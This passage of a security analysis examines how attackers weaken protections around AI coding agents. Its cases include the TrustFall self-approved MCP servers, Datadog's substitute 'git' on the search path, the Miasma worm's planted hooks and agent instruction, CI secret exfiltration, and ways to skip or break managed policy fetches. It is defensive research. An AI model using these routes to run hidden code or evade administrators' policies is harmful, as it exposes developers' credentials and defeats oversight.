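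Suppose several agents load the same configuration for NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's toolkit for adding rules to applications built on language models. Deleting a rule from that configuration would remove it from every agent.

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) list 193 main threats to systems in which several agents work together. They prepared long technical descriptions of such systems, with NeMo Guardrails among the topics, and prompted a generative model to look for threats in them. The model produced about 1,700 candidates, which a professional with an Nvidia certification reviewed for plausibility. This kind of threat modelling can identify plausible attacks, but it doesn't measure how often they succeed or how much damage they do.

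The comparison with separate policy files is less one-sided than it first appears. Suppose there are *n* agents and an attacker has a probability *p* of being able to change any one policy file, independently of the others. On average, *np* agents end up with weakened rules whether they share a file or not. The difference is in how the damage is distributed:

| | Separate files | One shared file |
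|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one agent is weakened | 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ | *p* |
| Chance that all agents are weakened | *p*ⁿ | *p* |

With 50 agents and *p* = 1%, separate files give a 39% chance that at least one agent is weakened, but almost no chance that all are. With a shared file, both chances are 1%. Sharing is therefore safer if the organisation can protect one file much better than 50, and if a failure across the whole fleet would not be disastrous. The calculation somewhat overstates the safety of separate files, because the same administrator or stolen credential can often change all 50.

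*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system in which each agent has its own record of permitted tasks, which its team manages through an API, and all agents share a central list of known attack patterns. When an administrator adds a pattern to the list, every agent starts blocking it. Deleting a pattern would likewise remove that protection from every agent. The individual records have version histories, which make it easier to find and reverse a bad change.

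Research on guardrails often assumes that attackers can't change the guard's settings. *QuadSentinel* (2025) proposes a guard for groups of agents. Its threat model lets an attacker control user messages, web text, tool outputs and messages between agents, but not the guard's configuration, which the design protects with signatures checked at startup. A guard that performs well under this assumption gives no protection against someone who can use its management interface to issue a new, properly signed policy.

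### Separating everyday use from control

The most direct remedy is to use one credential for using the agent and another for changing its protections. In OpenClaw, the owner can do this by giving the everyday browser a device token without the approvals and administration permissions. A thief with that token could still read messages and send requests to the agent, but the gateway would block attempts to turn off approvals or move commands out of the container. The owner would need another credential for configuration work, perhaps in a separate browser profile. Separate credentials help only if the protections are already on, because the write permission lets a client use tools. In an installation that runs commands without prompts, the thief could cause serious harm without changing a setting.

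Loosening a protection should need an additional approval. If *U*(*s*) is again the set of actions that the agent may take without asking under settings *s*, a change from *s* to new settings *t* is safe to apply immediately when

*U*(*t*) ⊆ *U*(*s*)

since the agent gains no new actions. An owner who suspects an attack can then lock the agent down at once. For every other change, the program should ask. Some cases are easy to classify, such as changing from "ask every time" to "never ask". A new MCP server is harder, because the program can't know everything the server might do, so it should treat the addition as loosening.

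The approval also has to come through a channel that the first credential can't use. The token in depthfirst's attack had both administration and approvals rights, so a confirmation sent through the same API would have let the thief approve their own request. An owner with no colleague to give a second approval could confirm the change on a separate device or at the gateway's own terminal. This is slower, especially for someone away from home, and owners who change settings often will be tempted to turn the confirmation requirement off.

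A permitted-key list limits which model-requested changes can reach this approval step. Few routine requests need to change the sandbox or the gateway's sign-in rules, so blocking such changes rarely disrupts normal work and spares the owner some prompts.

A change log can shorten the time that a weakened setting stays in place, though it can't stop an attack that takes milliseconds. The log should record the credential used, the old value and the new one, and the program should alert the owner whenever a change weakens a protection. The credential used to change a setting shouldn't also be able to alter the log or the alert's destination. CVE-2026-45006 exposed settings for where OpenClaw sent its telemetry, so an alert that relied on those settings might never have reached the owner. With a shared policy, administrators can apply a change to a few agents first, so they have time to act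 on an alert before the change reaches the rest of the fleet.

After an alert, the owner has to restore the settings and revoke the credential. When an administrator changes a person's role, OpenClaw immediately closes that person's active connections. Changing a role doesn't affect the shared gateway token, which isn't tied to any one person, so the owner has to replace it on every device that uses it.

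## From May 2026: the dispute over what trusting a folder permits

People disagree about what a user permits by trusting a folder, even when the agent waits for the user's answer before applying the project's settings. Accepting one short trust prompt can start programs, add allow rules and change environment variables. Anthropic holds that a user who accepts has agreed to all of this. Adversa AI objects that the prompt doesn't tell users what they are agreeing to.

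Once a user accepts the prompt to trust a folder, the agent program treats anything the project's settings can make it do as permitted. The dispute is about the effects that the user did not expect. A vendor can reduce these by explaining more in the prompt or by letting a project's settings do less.

### TrustFall: one keypress in four agents

Adversa AI published *TrustFall* on 7 May 2026. Adversa researcher Rony Utevsky built a project that defined an MCP server and included a settings file approving it in advance. When he opened the project in Claude Code 2.1.129 and pressed Enter at the trust prompt, the server started before the model had done anything. It ran outside any sandbox with the user's full permissions. A malicious server could therefore read login keys, cloud credentials and the source code of other projects, and keep a connection open to an attacker's machine.

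The project doesn't need a separate script file, because the server's definition can contain the whole program. A scanner that only checks script files would miss it. The same demonstration worked in Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI with equivalent configuration files. In all four tools, accepting the trust prompt could start the project's MCP servers without another prompt.

| Agent | Prompt mentioned MCP servers | Prompt listed each server | Preselected answer |
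|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Before version 2.1, Claude Code's prompt gave users more information. It included a warning that the project's MCP file could execute code, and an option to trust the folder with the MCP servers turned off. The newer prompt contains the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a notice that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files in the folder. But an MCP server is a separate program that can reach files outside that folder.

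Gemini CLI's list is the most informative of the four, but the project's author chooses the server names it shows. Adversa AI called its example server "linter", after a common type of tool that checks code for mistakes. A user who reads that name learns that a program will start but not what it will do. Showing the full command would help some users, though Adversa AI describes a related attack on Cursor in which part of a long command scrolled out of view before the user approved it.

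### Anthropic's case: the user was asked

Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. According to Adversa AI's appendix, Anthropic regards the trust prompt as the security boundary, so a user who accepts it consents to all of the project's configuration. The 2025 flaw bypassed that boundary because MCP servers started before the user answered the prompt. In TrustFall they start afterwards, which Anthropic considers correct behaviour.

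Anthropic did not respond to Help Net Security's request for comment for *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, so this account of its reasoning comes from its critic. The account is consistent with Anthropic's documentation, which recommends project settings for the permissions, hooks and MCP servers that a team shares, and for giving all collaborators the same tools.

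There are good arguments for this position. The user was asked, and refusing stops the attack. Many developers who clone a project then build it or run its tests, which runs the author's code with the same rights, so for them a malicious MCP server adds little risk. Extra questions also have a drawback, because people who see many routine questions stop reading them. If 20 developers each had to approve three servers, they would answer 60 questions between them.

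The comparison with building the project is weaker when someone opens an unfamiliar repository in an agent to check whether it is safe to build, because accepting the trust prompt may run the repository's code before the agent has read it.

### Adversa AI's reply: a project should not approve its own helpers

Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may decide what trusting a folder permits. It objects to the prompt's wording and to letting a project supply an approval that should come from the user. The TrustFall project's own settings file approved its MCP servers in advance, so Claude Code did not ask the user about them separately. Anthropic now writes that a cloned repository cannot approve its own servers, but describes this rule only for folders that the user has not trusted.

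This second objection weakens the argument from shared settings, because a team can share a server's definition without sharing its approval. In the team of 20, everyone would still get the same tools, and each developer would answer three questions, one per server. That is little work for keeping strangers from approving servers on the team's behalf. A coding agent from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building language-model applications, already works this way. According to LangChain's *load_mcp_server_trust_lists*, the agent reads approvals from the user's own configuration and from environment variables, never from a file in the repository.

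Adversa AI proposes three changes to Claude Code:

1. Ignore MCP approvals and allow rules in every settings file inside the project, including the personal copy, since a malicious repository can include that file too.
2. Show a separate prompt for MCP servers, with refusal preselected.
3. Ask once about each new server, by name, even if the user's own settings approve it.

The first change reduces *W*, and the other two enlarge *V*. The third is weak unless each approval covers a server's command as well as its name, because an attacker can keep the name and change the command. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes this flaw in Cursor, which in 2025 tied each approval to the server's name.

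Adversa AI also points to an inconsistency in the warnings. In the version it tested, a project whose settings selected the mode that skips approval prompts triggered a second warning in red, with "No, exit" preselected. A project whose settings approved its own MCP servers triggered no second warning, although those servers run without any action by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings act on different surfaces, and that the extra warning adds a defence on one surface without implying that the other lacks a boundary.

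A more practical reason for the difference is that teams often share tools but rarely need to turn off every colleague's prompts. But this only justifies sharing the tool definitions. A project can no longer select the mode that turns off prompts, so the two settings are now treated even more differently.

Administrators can already block self-approved servers through managed settings. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that his company had not often seen organisations do so.

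### What ran after consent in Datadog's tests

By August 2026, reviewers had learned to look for malicious hooks, so Datadog Security Labs looked for ways to run a repository's code without a hook once the user had trusted the repository. Its *Only the command-hook branch gets a second review* describes tests of Codex CLI 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185 on macOS.

Codex requires a separate review for hooks. Since version 0.129.0, it has computed a hash, a short fingerprint, of each hook's exact definition and skipped the hook until the user reviews that definition. Managed hooks are exempt. The review doesn't cover the contents of a script that the hook runs, so a contributor could change the script later without triggering another review. MCP servers don't get a separate review. When the researchers trusted a project that defined an MCP server, Codex started the server immediately.

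In Claude Code, the researchers used a project setting to change the search path, the list of folders the system searches when given only a program's name. They put a folder from the repository at the front of the list and placed a program called "git" inside it. Claude Code ran this program during startup as part of its routine inspection of the project. The program then passed the request to the real Git, so the session continued normally.

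A prompt that listed every hook and MCP server would not have revealed the substitute. A prompt could also have reported the changed search path, but to understand the warning, the user would have needed to know that Claude Code runs Git at startup and how the system finds it. Adversa AI's three changes would not have blocked this route either. There are probably too many such routes for any prompt to explain, so reducing *W* looks more promising than enlarging *V*.

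On 9 November 2026, Anthropic changed how Claude Code finds the programs it starts itself, such as Git. It now skips search-path entries that are relative to the current folder, the kind Datadog had used. Anthropic lists this change for Windows only, but Datadog tested on macOS.

Datadog Security Labs advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. The advice is sound, and in giving it Datadog accepts Anthropic's broad meaning of trust. If trust means that, the trust prompt could include the same advice in one sentence.

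### Consent to settings that change later

Coding agents share a weakness with Workspace Trust, which is that a user's consent to trust a folder also covers files added later. In February 2026, Mindgard reported that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI continued to trust a folder after its settings had changed. If a colleague's update replaced an MCP server's command, the agent would run the new command without asking.

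All three vendors closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability. According to Mindgard, Anthropic held that trusting a workspace means trusting its contents as they change, and that users should rely on normal practices such as code review. OpenAI added that asking users for approval again after every change could lead them to approve without reading.

Mindgard wants agents to record hashes of the relevant settings when the user consents. If the settings later differ, the agent would show what changed and who changed it, then ask for consent again. Visual Studio Code already requires confirmation when an MCP server's configuration changes. Mindgard expects few extra prompts because the files containing these settings rarely change, but it gives no figures. An organisation could easily check this by counting how many past commits in its own repositories changed these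 files.

### Headless runs: nobody to ask

An agent on a build server may run for every proposed code change. Anthropic writes that in such a headless run, Claude Code can't show its approval prompt for MCP servers and loads the project's servers without approval.

Adversa AI tested this with Anthropic's official integration for GitHub's build service. The integration automatically turns on a project's MCP servers, so a malicious code contribution only has to include an MCP file. In a test on the company's own repository, the MCP server took seconds to send the researchers all the build machine's environment variables, including a secret they had planted. On a real build machine, those variables might include deployment keys or cloud credentials.

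Anthropic's strongest argument, that the user was asked, doesn't apply here. The operator chose to run the agent on the repository before the stranger's contribution existed. A build server that tests contributions already runs strangers' code, so careful operators keep secrets away from those jobs. But a job that runs an agent usually needs at least one secret, the credential for the agent's model.

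In a headless run, the operator's decisions have to replace the prompt, and they have to be stored where the contributor can't edit them.

| What the prompt does in an interactive session | What can replace it in a headless run |
|---|---|
| Establishes that the user trusts the folder | The operator lists the repositories and reviewed branches on which the agent may run |
| Activates the project's settings | The agent ignores them, or reads them from a reviewed branch |
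| Lets MCP servers start | The operator supplies a fixed list of servers at launch |
| Lets a person refuse | The job stops with an error if the project requests anything else |

Claude Code has options to ignore project settings entirely, to load only the servers that the operator supplies, and to block particular servers by name. Blocking by name is the weakest, since a contributor can rename a server. The servers load by default, so the operator has to know about these options. Gemini CLI's folder-trust feature is safer because it stops the run instead.

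Adversa AI recommends running Claude Code only on branches whose commits someone has reviewed, and keeping deployment keys and production credentials off the machine. It also suggests a check that blocks any contribution changing the MCP file until a person approves it. The check has to finish before the agent starts, and its definition must come from a reviewed branch, or the contributor could remove it.

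Teams that want an agent to review strangers' contributions can't wait until after the review to run it. They could start the agent in a copy of the branch that has already been reviewed and give it the proposed changes as text. Hostile text could still influence the model, but the contributor's settings would not take effect.

### The Miasma worm

In June 2026, attackers used project settings to attack real repositories. The Miasma worm, a variant of the Mini Shai-Hulud malware, stole credentials from developers' machines and used them to spread. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* reports that on 3 June the worm began adding its program directly to GitHub projects, along with files that would make common development tools run it.

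| Tool | What the worm planted | When the program ran |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A hook in the project's settings | At the start of a session |
| Gemini CLI | A hook in the project's settings | At the start of a session |
| Cursor | An instruction telling the agent to run the program | When the model followed the instruction |
| Visual Studio Code | An automatic task | When the user opened the folder |
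| npm | A changed test script | When someone ran the tests |

The worm changed five repositories belonging to one developer within 49 seconds. SafeDep found 123 repositories with the planted hooks for both Claude Code and Gemini CLI. This is a minimum, because GitHub's search covers only each repository's default branch. One affected project was Microsoft's Azure/durabletask, where the attacker used a real contributor's stolen token and dated the change to 2020 to make it less noticeable.

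On 5 June, GitHub disabled 73 repositories across four Microsoft organisations, according to Vaughan (2026). Fogel (2026), in *Your agents answer to Hades*, writes that the worm reached 73 Microsoft repositories, but disabling a repository doesn't prove that it was infected. SafeDep counted repositories rather than machines, so the number of infected machines is unclear. The counts also don't separate infections that came through an agent from those that came through Visual Studio Code or npm.

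The accounts also differ on whether victims saw a prompt. Fogel writes that several of the hooks ran without one. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* explains that tools running such files when a folder opens or a session starts mostly show a one-time trust prompt first. Both can be true, because a developer who had already trusted the project would not see the prompt again.

This is a serious problem for Anthropic's reliance on consent and code review. Developers may have trusted these projects long before the worm changed them. The attacker also used stolen credentials to write directly to main branches, so reviewers had no chance to reject the changes.

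Adversa AI's three changes would not have stopped the worm in Claude Code either, because they cover MCP servers and allow rules, and the worm used a hook. Adversa AI's broader principle, that project files should not be able to enable unsandboxed code, would have covered the hook. Mindgard's proposal to ask again after a change would have covered it too. Vaughan lists Codex among 15 tools that the worm targeted, and Codex's separate review should have held back a new hook until the user approved it.

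Even a perfect trust prompt in every agent would have left the worm other ways to run. It could run through an ordinary npm test, which supports the argument that developers who build a project already trust its code. According to the security company Tenable, the worm, like Mini Shai-Hulud, also added hooks to agents' settings in the user's home folder. No project's trust prompt applies to those settings.

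### What a study of trust prompts would need to measure

Adversa AI is confident that users don't make an informed decision, but it didn't test any users. Anthropic hasn't published evidence that they do. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, most respondents who understood the risks of automatic approval said they would or might keep using it, which is a reason to measure understanding and behaviour separately.

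To measure understanding, researchers could show developers a prompt and ask them to tick, on a list, the effects that accepting it would permit. The list should include starting a program before the first request, reading files outside the folder, and running settings that another contributor adds next month. It should also include some effects that the prompt doesn't permit, so that people who tick everything don't appear well informed. The effects in *W* that participants don't tick are an estimate of *W* ∖ *V*.

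To measure behaviour, the study would need both honest and hostile projects. If a new warning lowers the acceptance rate for both kinds from 95% to 75%, participants have become more cautious but no better at telling them apart. With a better prompt, the acceptance rate for honest projects exceeds the rate for hostile ones by a wider margin. The hostile projects should have ordinary-looking server names, because a real attacker would choose such names.

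The researchers should assign prompts at random and vary the wording separately from the preselected answer. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether people refused because they understood the risk or because pressing Enter now meant "no". Participants should believe they are testing something else, such as the agent's usefulness, and should see the prompt repeatedly over several weeks so that habits can form. To detect a fall in *h* from 90% to 80% at 5% significance and 80% power, the study would need about 200 participants for each version of the prompt.

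If most participants already expect a trusted project to start programs with full access to their files, Anthropic's position is much stronger. If a clearer prompt increases *a* − *h*, vendors have good reason to adopt it. If participants understand the clearer prompt and accept hostile projects anyway, better wording won't protect them, and vendors will have to limit what a project's settings can do.

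## During 2026: agents that refuse to start without a valid policy

An organisation can deploy managed settings if it doesn't want each developer to decide what a project may do. In Claude Code, these settings can make the program ignore every permission rule in user and project files, or block the mode that skips approval prompts. They work only if the program can find and read the policy. According to Anthropic's documentation of November 2026, some failures stop Claude Code from starting, while others leave it running without the policy.

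### Where Claude Code looks for a policy

Claude Code checks four places for managed settings, in this order:

1. Anthropic's servers, which deliver the settings that administrators enter in a web console, or a gateway that the company runs itself.
2. A device-management policy, which macOS or Windows keeps where ordinary users can't change it.
3. Files in a system folder, where writing normally requires administrator rights.
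4. On Windows, the user's own part of the registry, the system's settings database. The user can edit this part, so Claude Code consults it only if the administrators' sources are absent.

By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy setting and ignores the others, apart from a few security settings that it reads from all the administrators' sources. A company can therefore lose a policy even when nothing fails. Suppose its deny rules are in the system file, and someone uses the web console to choose a default model for everyone. The console ranks higher than the file, so each machine that receives the console's settings stops applying the deny rules. Claude Code shows no warning, although its status command lists the sources it skipped.

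Since version 2.1.242, administrators can have Claude Code merge their settings sources instead. Claude Code then applies the strictest value that any source gives for a lock, a setting that stops lower scopes from loosening a protection. It also combines lists, including allow rules and hooks, so a lower-ranked source can add permissions. Anthropic therefore advises merging only if administrators control every source below the highest-ranked one.

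### Absent, unreachable, unreadable or partly invalid

A policy can fail to take effect in four ways, and Claude Code's response depends on the details.

| Failure | What happened | Claude Code's response |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No file, profile or registry value exists | Starts without that source |
| Absent | The file exists but is empty | Treats it as a policy with no settings |
| Unreachable | The server doesn't answer, but the machine has a cached copy | Starts on the cached settings |
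| Unreachable | The server doesn't answer, and there is no cached copy | Starts without server-managed settings, but applies any policy stored on the device |
| Unreadable | The operating system denies access to the file | Starts without that source's policy |
| Unreadable | A disk error or similar fault prevents reading | Exits, unless another administrators' source supplies a policy |
| Unreadable | The contents aren't valid JSON, the format of the settings | Refuses to start, even if another source supplies a valid policy |
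| Partly invalid | Some values fail validation | Starts, drops or tightens the invalid values, and reports them |

Claude Code can't treat every missing policy as a failure, because someone who uses it at home has no managed settings. It also can't distinguish that person's machine from a company laptop whose policy file has disappeared. The remedy is device-management software, which runs outside the agent and restores the policy on a schedule.

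Under the rule for empty files, if a deployment tool creates the policy file but fails before writing to it, Claude Code starts normally without any protection from that file. But if the tool fails halfway through writing, the contents are not valid JSON and Claude Code refuses to start.

Treating a denied read differently from a disk error is harder to justify. If an administrator makes the policy file readable only by root, Claude Code can't open it because it runs under the developer's account, and every session starts without that policy. The status and diagnostic commands record the failure and a headless run prints it, but a developer who never uses those commands may not find out. After a disk error, every session exits with a message to contact an administrator.

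In both cases, the program detects that a policy exists but can't determine what it contains. An attacker would struggle to cause the denied read, since changing the permissions on a system file takes administrator rights. But an administrator could easily cause it by accident and leave a whole fleet unprotected. Refusing to start would reveal the mistake on the first machine. Claude Code does take one precaution by treating the unreadable file as present, so the user's own registry values can't take its place.

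Anthropic is strictest about a managed policy that Claude Code can read but can't parse, in which case the program stops and names the faulty source. In a headless run, it skips a user or project file with the same fault. Stricter treatment makes sense for managed settings because administrators mostly use them to impose restrictions, and skipping the file would remove every restriction in it. However, a malformed value in the user's part of the Windows registry never prevents a start.

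Companies can also have a helper program compute the policy at startup. If the helper's output still contains an error after Claude Code has repaired what it can, Claude Code refuses to start.

### When the policy server doesn't answer

Claude Code requests server-managed settings at startup and then every hour. If the startup request fails, it uses the settings from its last successful fetch and warns the user in interactive sessions. These cached settings may be out of date, but they are usually close to the current ones. Claude Code does not apply a few cached values, such as proxy addresses, until the server confirms them.

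A machine that has never fetched the settings has no older policy to use, so the session starts with only the policies stored on the device, if there are any. Even when the first fetch succeeds, the restrictions can be missing for a short time. Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the settings if the developer signs in during startup, but otherwise it opens the session while the request is still in progress. A disposable build machine that starts from a clean image has no cached settings, so every run is a first launch.

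Administrators who find this too permissive can turn on forceRemoteSettingsRefresh, which makes Claude Code wait at startup for a fresh copy of the policy and exit if it can't get one. The setting normally arrives from the server with the rest of the policy, too late to protect the first launch. Claude Code then saves the setting and enforces it at every later start. To protect the first launch too, administrators can put the setting in the device-management policy or the system file. Claude Code applies it from any source that administrators control.

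The sign-in commands are exempt from this check because an expired login can cause the fetch to fail. Without the exemption, a developer whose login had expired could not sign in again to fetch the policy.

Anthropic can also require an organisation's settings before a session starts. Claude Code then starts only if it can fetch the settings or has a recent cached copy. A short outage therefore stops few users, but a new machine has no cached copy and can't start until it fetches the settings. Clients that use a company's own gateway don't fall back on cached settings, and they exit after nearly any failed fetch at startup.

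All these rules apply only at startup. The hourly refresh fails open, so a running session continues if the server doesn't answer. An administrator who tightens a rule in an emergency can't be sure the change has reached a session that has been open all day.

### Server settings that need the developer's approval

A developer can also refuse part of a server-managed policy. In an interactive session, Claude Code asks for approval before it applies a hook, a proxy address or a setting that weakens the sandbox's isolation. If the developer refuses, the program exits.

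This limits what someone with a stolen console credential can do to the people who receive the settings. But Anthropic's list of settings that need approval doesn't include permission rules, so the thief could delete a deny rule without triggering a prompt. Headless runs, the chat panel of the Visual Studio Code extension and the desktop application's coding tab can't show the prompt, so Claude Code applies the settings for that run without asking and postpones the prompt until the next interactive session. A build server would therefore run a hostile hook that a developer at a terminal might have refused.

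### How Claude Code treats an invalid value

A policy can be valid JSON and still contain a mistake, such as a number where a list is required. The web console warns administrators about many such mistakes but lets them save the policy anyway, partly because its checker may not support the newest settings.

Since version 2.1.282, when Claude Code cannot read the value of a setting that has a single restrictive value, it assumes the restrictive one until an administrator corrects the setting. For example, if the value for the lock on permission rules is unreadable, the lock stays on. This avoids stopping every session over one bad value, which would be disruptive, and ignoring the value, which could remove a protection. If someone has merely put quotation marks around "true" or "false", Claude Code usually accepts the intended value and asks for the quotation marks to be removed.

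Lists are harder because the missing restriction could be anything. Let *A* be the set of actions that a policy's allow rules grant, and *D* the set that its deny rules forbid. The administrator intends to grant *A* ∖ *D*, everything in *A* that isn't in *D*. If the deny list is unreadable and the program ignores it, the policy grants all of *A*. Since *D* might have covered everything in *A*, the only set of grants guaranteed to lie within *A* ∖ *D* is the empty set.

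While Claude Code can't read a policy's deny list or ask list, it suspends that policy's allow rules and access to any additional folders the policy opened to the agent. Commands that the policy had approved in advance need approval again.

The same argument applies to a single unreadable entry, because that entry might also have covered anything in *A*. Claude Code accepts this for the sandbox but not for ordinary permission rules:

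| Invalid value in the managed policy | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| Whole deny or ask list for permissions | Suspends the policy's allow rules |
| One malformed deny rule for permissions | Skips that rule and keeps the allow rules |
| Any entry in the sandbox's list of denied domains | Suspends the policy's list of allowed domains |
| Any entry in the sandbox's lists of denied files | Suspends the lists that allow reading and writing |
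| The switch that turns the sandbox on | Treats it as on |
| The option that lets commands run outside the sandbox | Treats it as off |

A misspelled permission rule can therefore allow what the administrator meant to forbid, with only a warning. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps it considers mistakes in permission rules too common to justify suspending every grant each time. An administrator who relies on a particular deny rule should check that the program accepted it.

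Suspending the grants also doesn't restore the deny rules. If the list containing a deny rule for a password file becomes unreadable, Claude Code no longer blocks the file outright. An attempt to read the file goes through whatever review the session's mode provides, and the developer's own allow rules may approve it. Administrators can keep those rules from approving it by setting the lock that makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from outside the managed policy.

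### Settings that Anthropic lets fail open

If the value of disableAllHooks is invalid, Claude Code drops it and reports it instead of assuming "true". Assuming "true" would turn off all hooks, including any that an organisation uses to block dangerous tool calls or keep an audit record. Whether a setting has a strict value depends on what else the policy contains, which is presumably why Anthropic had to decide setting by setting.

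Another exception, failIfUnavailable, determines what happens when the sandbox is on but can't start, for example because a required program is missing. According to the *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins*, a tool from the AI security company PromptArmor, Claude Code exits if the value is "true", but shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox if it is "false", the default. Claude Code drops an invalid value because Anthropic didn't want one unreadable entry to stop sessions across a fleet.

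This exception can undo the strict treatment of the sandbox switch. Suppose both values are invalid, and a developer's laptop lacks a program that the sandbox needs. Claude Code assumes that the sandbox should be on and tries to start it. When that fails, it runs commands without the sandbox because it has dropped the invalid failIfUnavailable value. An administrator who wants to guarantee that commands run in the sandbox has to set failIfUnavailable correctly.

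Claude Code also ignores invalid limits on its own version number. A strict replacement would be hard to choose, since a limit that excluded every unsafe version could exclude every version. But a minimum version matters because Claude Code's current handling of invalid values is recent. Before version 2.1.283, one invalid value in the sandbox settings made Claude Code drop all of those settings except the credentials section. Entering a number instead of a list of domains could remove the setting that turned the sandbox on, along with every file and network restriction. If an invalid version limit lets an older copy start, that copy may drop the sandbox settings in the same way.

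### A variable in the shell that skips the fetch

Claude Code doesn't fetch server-managed settings if the developer's shell has an environment variable that selects a cloud provider, such as Amazon Bedrock, or one that sends the agent's requests to a different server address. Some companies set these variables as part of how they use Claude.

In this case, the program never contacts the policy server, so the server hasn't failed. The option to force a refresh doesn't help, because a session that skips the fetch also starts without waiting for it. A developer may have set the variable years ago for another project, or malware running under the developer's account could set it on purpose.

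Administrators can't clear the variable remotely, because it blocks the fetch that would deliver an empty value from the server. Setting an empty value in the device's own policy doesn't work either, because Claude Code checks whether to fetch before it applies managed environment values. The developer has to remove the variable from the shell or blank it in the user settings, so whether the more trusted server policy loads depends on a less trusted scope. Claude Code's diagnostic command reports the skipped fetch and its cause, so an organisation can at least look for affected machines.

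A session receives the policy of the organisation that owns its credential. Anthropic treats a company's developer-console account as a separate organisation from its Team or Enterprise account, so a build job that signs in with a console key doesn't receive the policy that covers the company's developers. The job can instead use a token from the Team or Enterprise account or read a policy file on its own machine.

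Anthropic calls server-managed settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary". Claude Code runs on the developer's computer, where it fetches the policy and enforces it on itself. On a device the company doesn't manage, the user can bypass the policy without administrator rights. Settings stored on a managed device are stronger because the operating system protects them from ordinary users and shell variables don't affect them. But a developer with administrator rights can still edit them, and they don't apply to other programs that call the model.

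Anthropic offers a hook that logs changes to settings files on the machine. It doesn't run when server-managed settings arrive or when a device-management policy changes, and it can't block a change to managed settings.

### What refusing to start would cost

Suppose an organisation's developers start the agent 5,000 times a day, and the policy server is available for 99.9% of those starts. The expected number of starts without a fresh policy is

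5,000 × (1 − 0.999) = 5

a day. If the agent fails closed, five starts a day end in an error message. If it carries on, five sessions a day run on an old policy or none. Either number looks tolerable for an organisation of that size.

Real outages aren't spread this evenly. A year of 250 eight-hour working days has 2,000 working hours, and 0.1% of that is two hours. If both hours fall on the same morning, at 625 starts an hour, the agent refuses 1,250 starts in a row and none for the rest of the year. The average is still five refusals a day, but nobody in the company can start the agent during those two hours.

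Part of that loss would have happened anyway. Claude Code's settings come from the same address as Anthropic's model service, so if the whole address is unreachable, a session that depends on it can't do much even if it starts. Refusing to start adds to the loss only when the settings fail to arrive but the model still works.

The average is more misleading when an attacker can cause the failure. Suppose one of the 5,000 daily starts involves an attack that the current policy would stop, such as a developer opening a hostile repository. If outages are random, the policy is missing during the attack on about one day in 1,000. If the attacker can block the fetch, for example by controlling the network the developer is using, the policy is missing during the attack every day.

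An attacker who blocks the policy fetch also raises the share of hostile starts among those without a policy. If outages are random, that share is the same as among all starts, 1 in 5,000 or 0.02%. If the attacker blocks the fetch for the hostile start, about six fetches fail each day, five by accident and one deliberately, so the share is about 17%. Under the 1% threshold from the earlier example of a delayed build, letting the agent continue is the better choice in the first case and refusal is better in the second.

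An attacker who blocks the policy fetch gains more when the machine has no cached settings. If a laptop fetched the policy yesterday, blocking today's fetch only keeps it from receiving changes made since then. A clean build machine has no cached copy, so blocking the fetch leaves it without any server-managed policy. An organisation could reasonably require a fresh policy on build machines and accept a recent cached copy on laptops.

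If an attacker takes the policy server offline for a day, failing closed stops all 5,000 starts. Developers would then have a reason to bypass the check, and they could do it with the environment variable that skips the fetch. A policy file on the device helps because it needs no server and still applies when a developer uses that variable.

### Codex: restrictions that administrators can only tighten

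Codex separates managed defaults, which users can change during a session, from requirements, which they can't. OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, as of June 2026, describes how an administrator lists the permitted values for approval policies and sandbox modes in the requirements. If a user's choice isn't on the list, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user. Command rules in the requirements can require a prompt or forbid a command but can't approve one, so a mistake there can't grant permission directly. *Running Codex safely* reports that OpenAI's own requirements permit only the two sandboxed modes, which excludes the mode with full access.

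Requirements can come from OpenAI's service, device management or a system file. Codex merges these sources field by field, and the higher-ranked source takes precedence where two set the same field. A company that sets one value in the cloud therefore keeps the other restrictions in its system file, unlike in Claude Code's default arrangement. Codex doesn't merge policies for groups of users. If two groups' policies match the same person, Codex uses only the first. A first policy that restricts only the sandbox therefore leaves the approval policy unrestricted, even if the second would have limited it.

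OpenAI's statements conflict on what Codex does when it can't reach the service that supplies its cloud requirements. When OpenAI (2026) added these requirements on 30 January, the feature failed open, and a developer's note listed failing closed as work still to do. On 27 February, OpenAI made the command-line program fail closed and planned to extend the change to the server component behind Codex's other interfaces. In an unofficial copy of the source code from April, Codex stops loading its configuration if it can't obtain the requirements for a Business or Enterprise account. Yet according to the June documentation, Codex continues without the cloud requirements if the fetch fails and no valid cached copy exists.

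The documentation may be out of date, or OpenAI may have reversed the change. An administrator can check a particular version by blocking the service on a test machine with no cached requirements and seeing whether Codex starts.

What an agent does when it can't fetch its policy matters more for Codex than for Claude Code, because Codex's cached copy expires sooner. In the April code, Codex tries up to five times within 15 seconds to fetch the requirements, and a cached copy lasts 30 minutes. A running program refreshes the copy every five minutes, but a laptop that was off overnight has no valid copy in the morning. If the fetch then fails, Codex either refuses to start or, as in the June description, starts without the cloud requirements. Claude Code would by default use yesterday's policy. The short lifetime keeps Codex from enforcing an outdated policy, but a morning outage could leave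 most developers with no cloud policy.

Cloud requirements also apply only to people who sign in with a ChatGPT Business or Enterprise account. They don't cover developers who use API keys, so an organisation with such developers needs the device-management policy or the system file, for the same reason as when Claude Code skips its fetch.

### A refusal with no policy behind it

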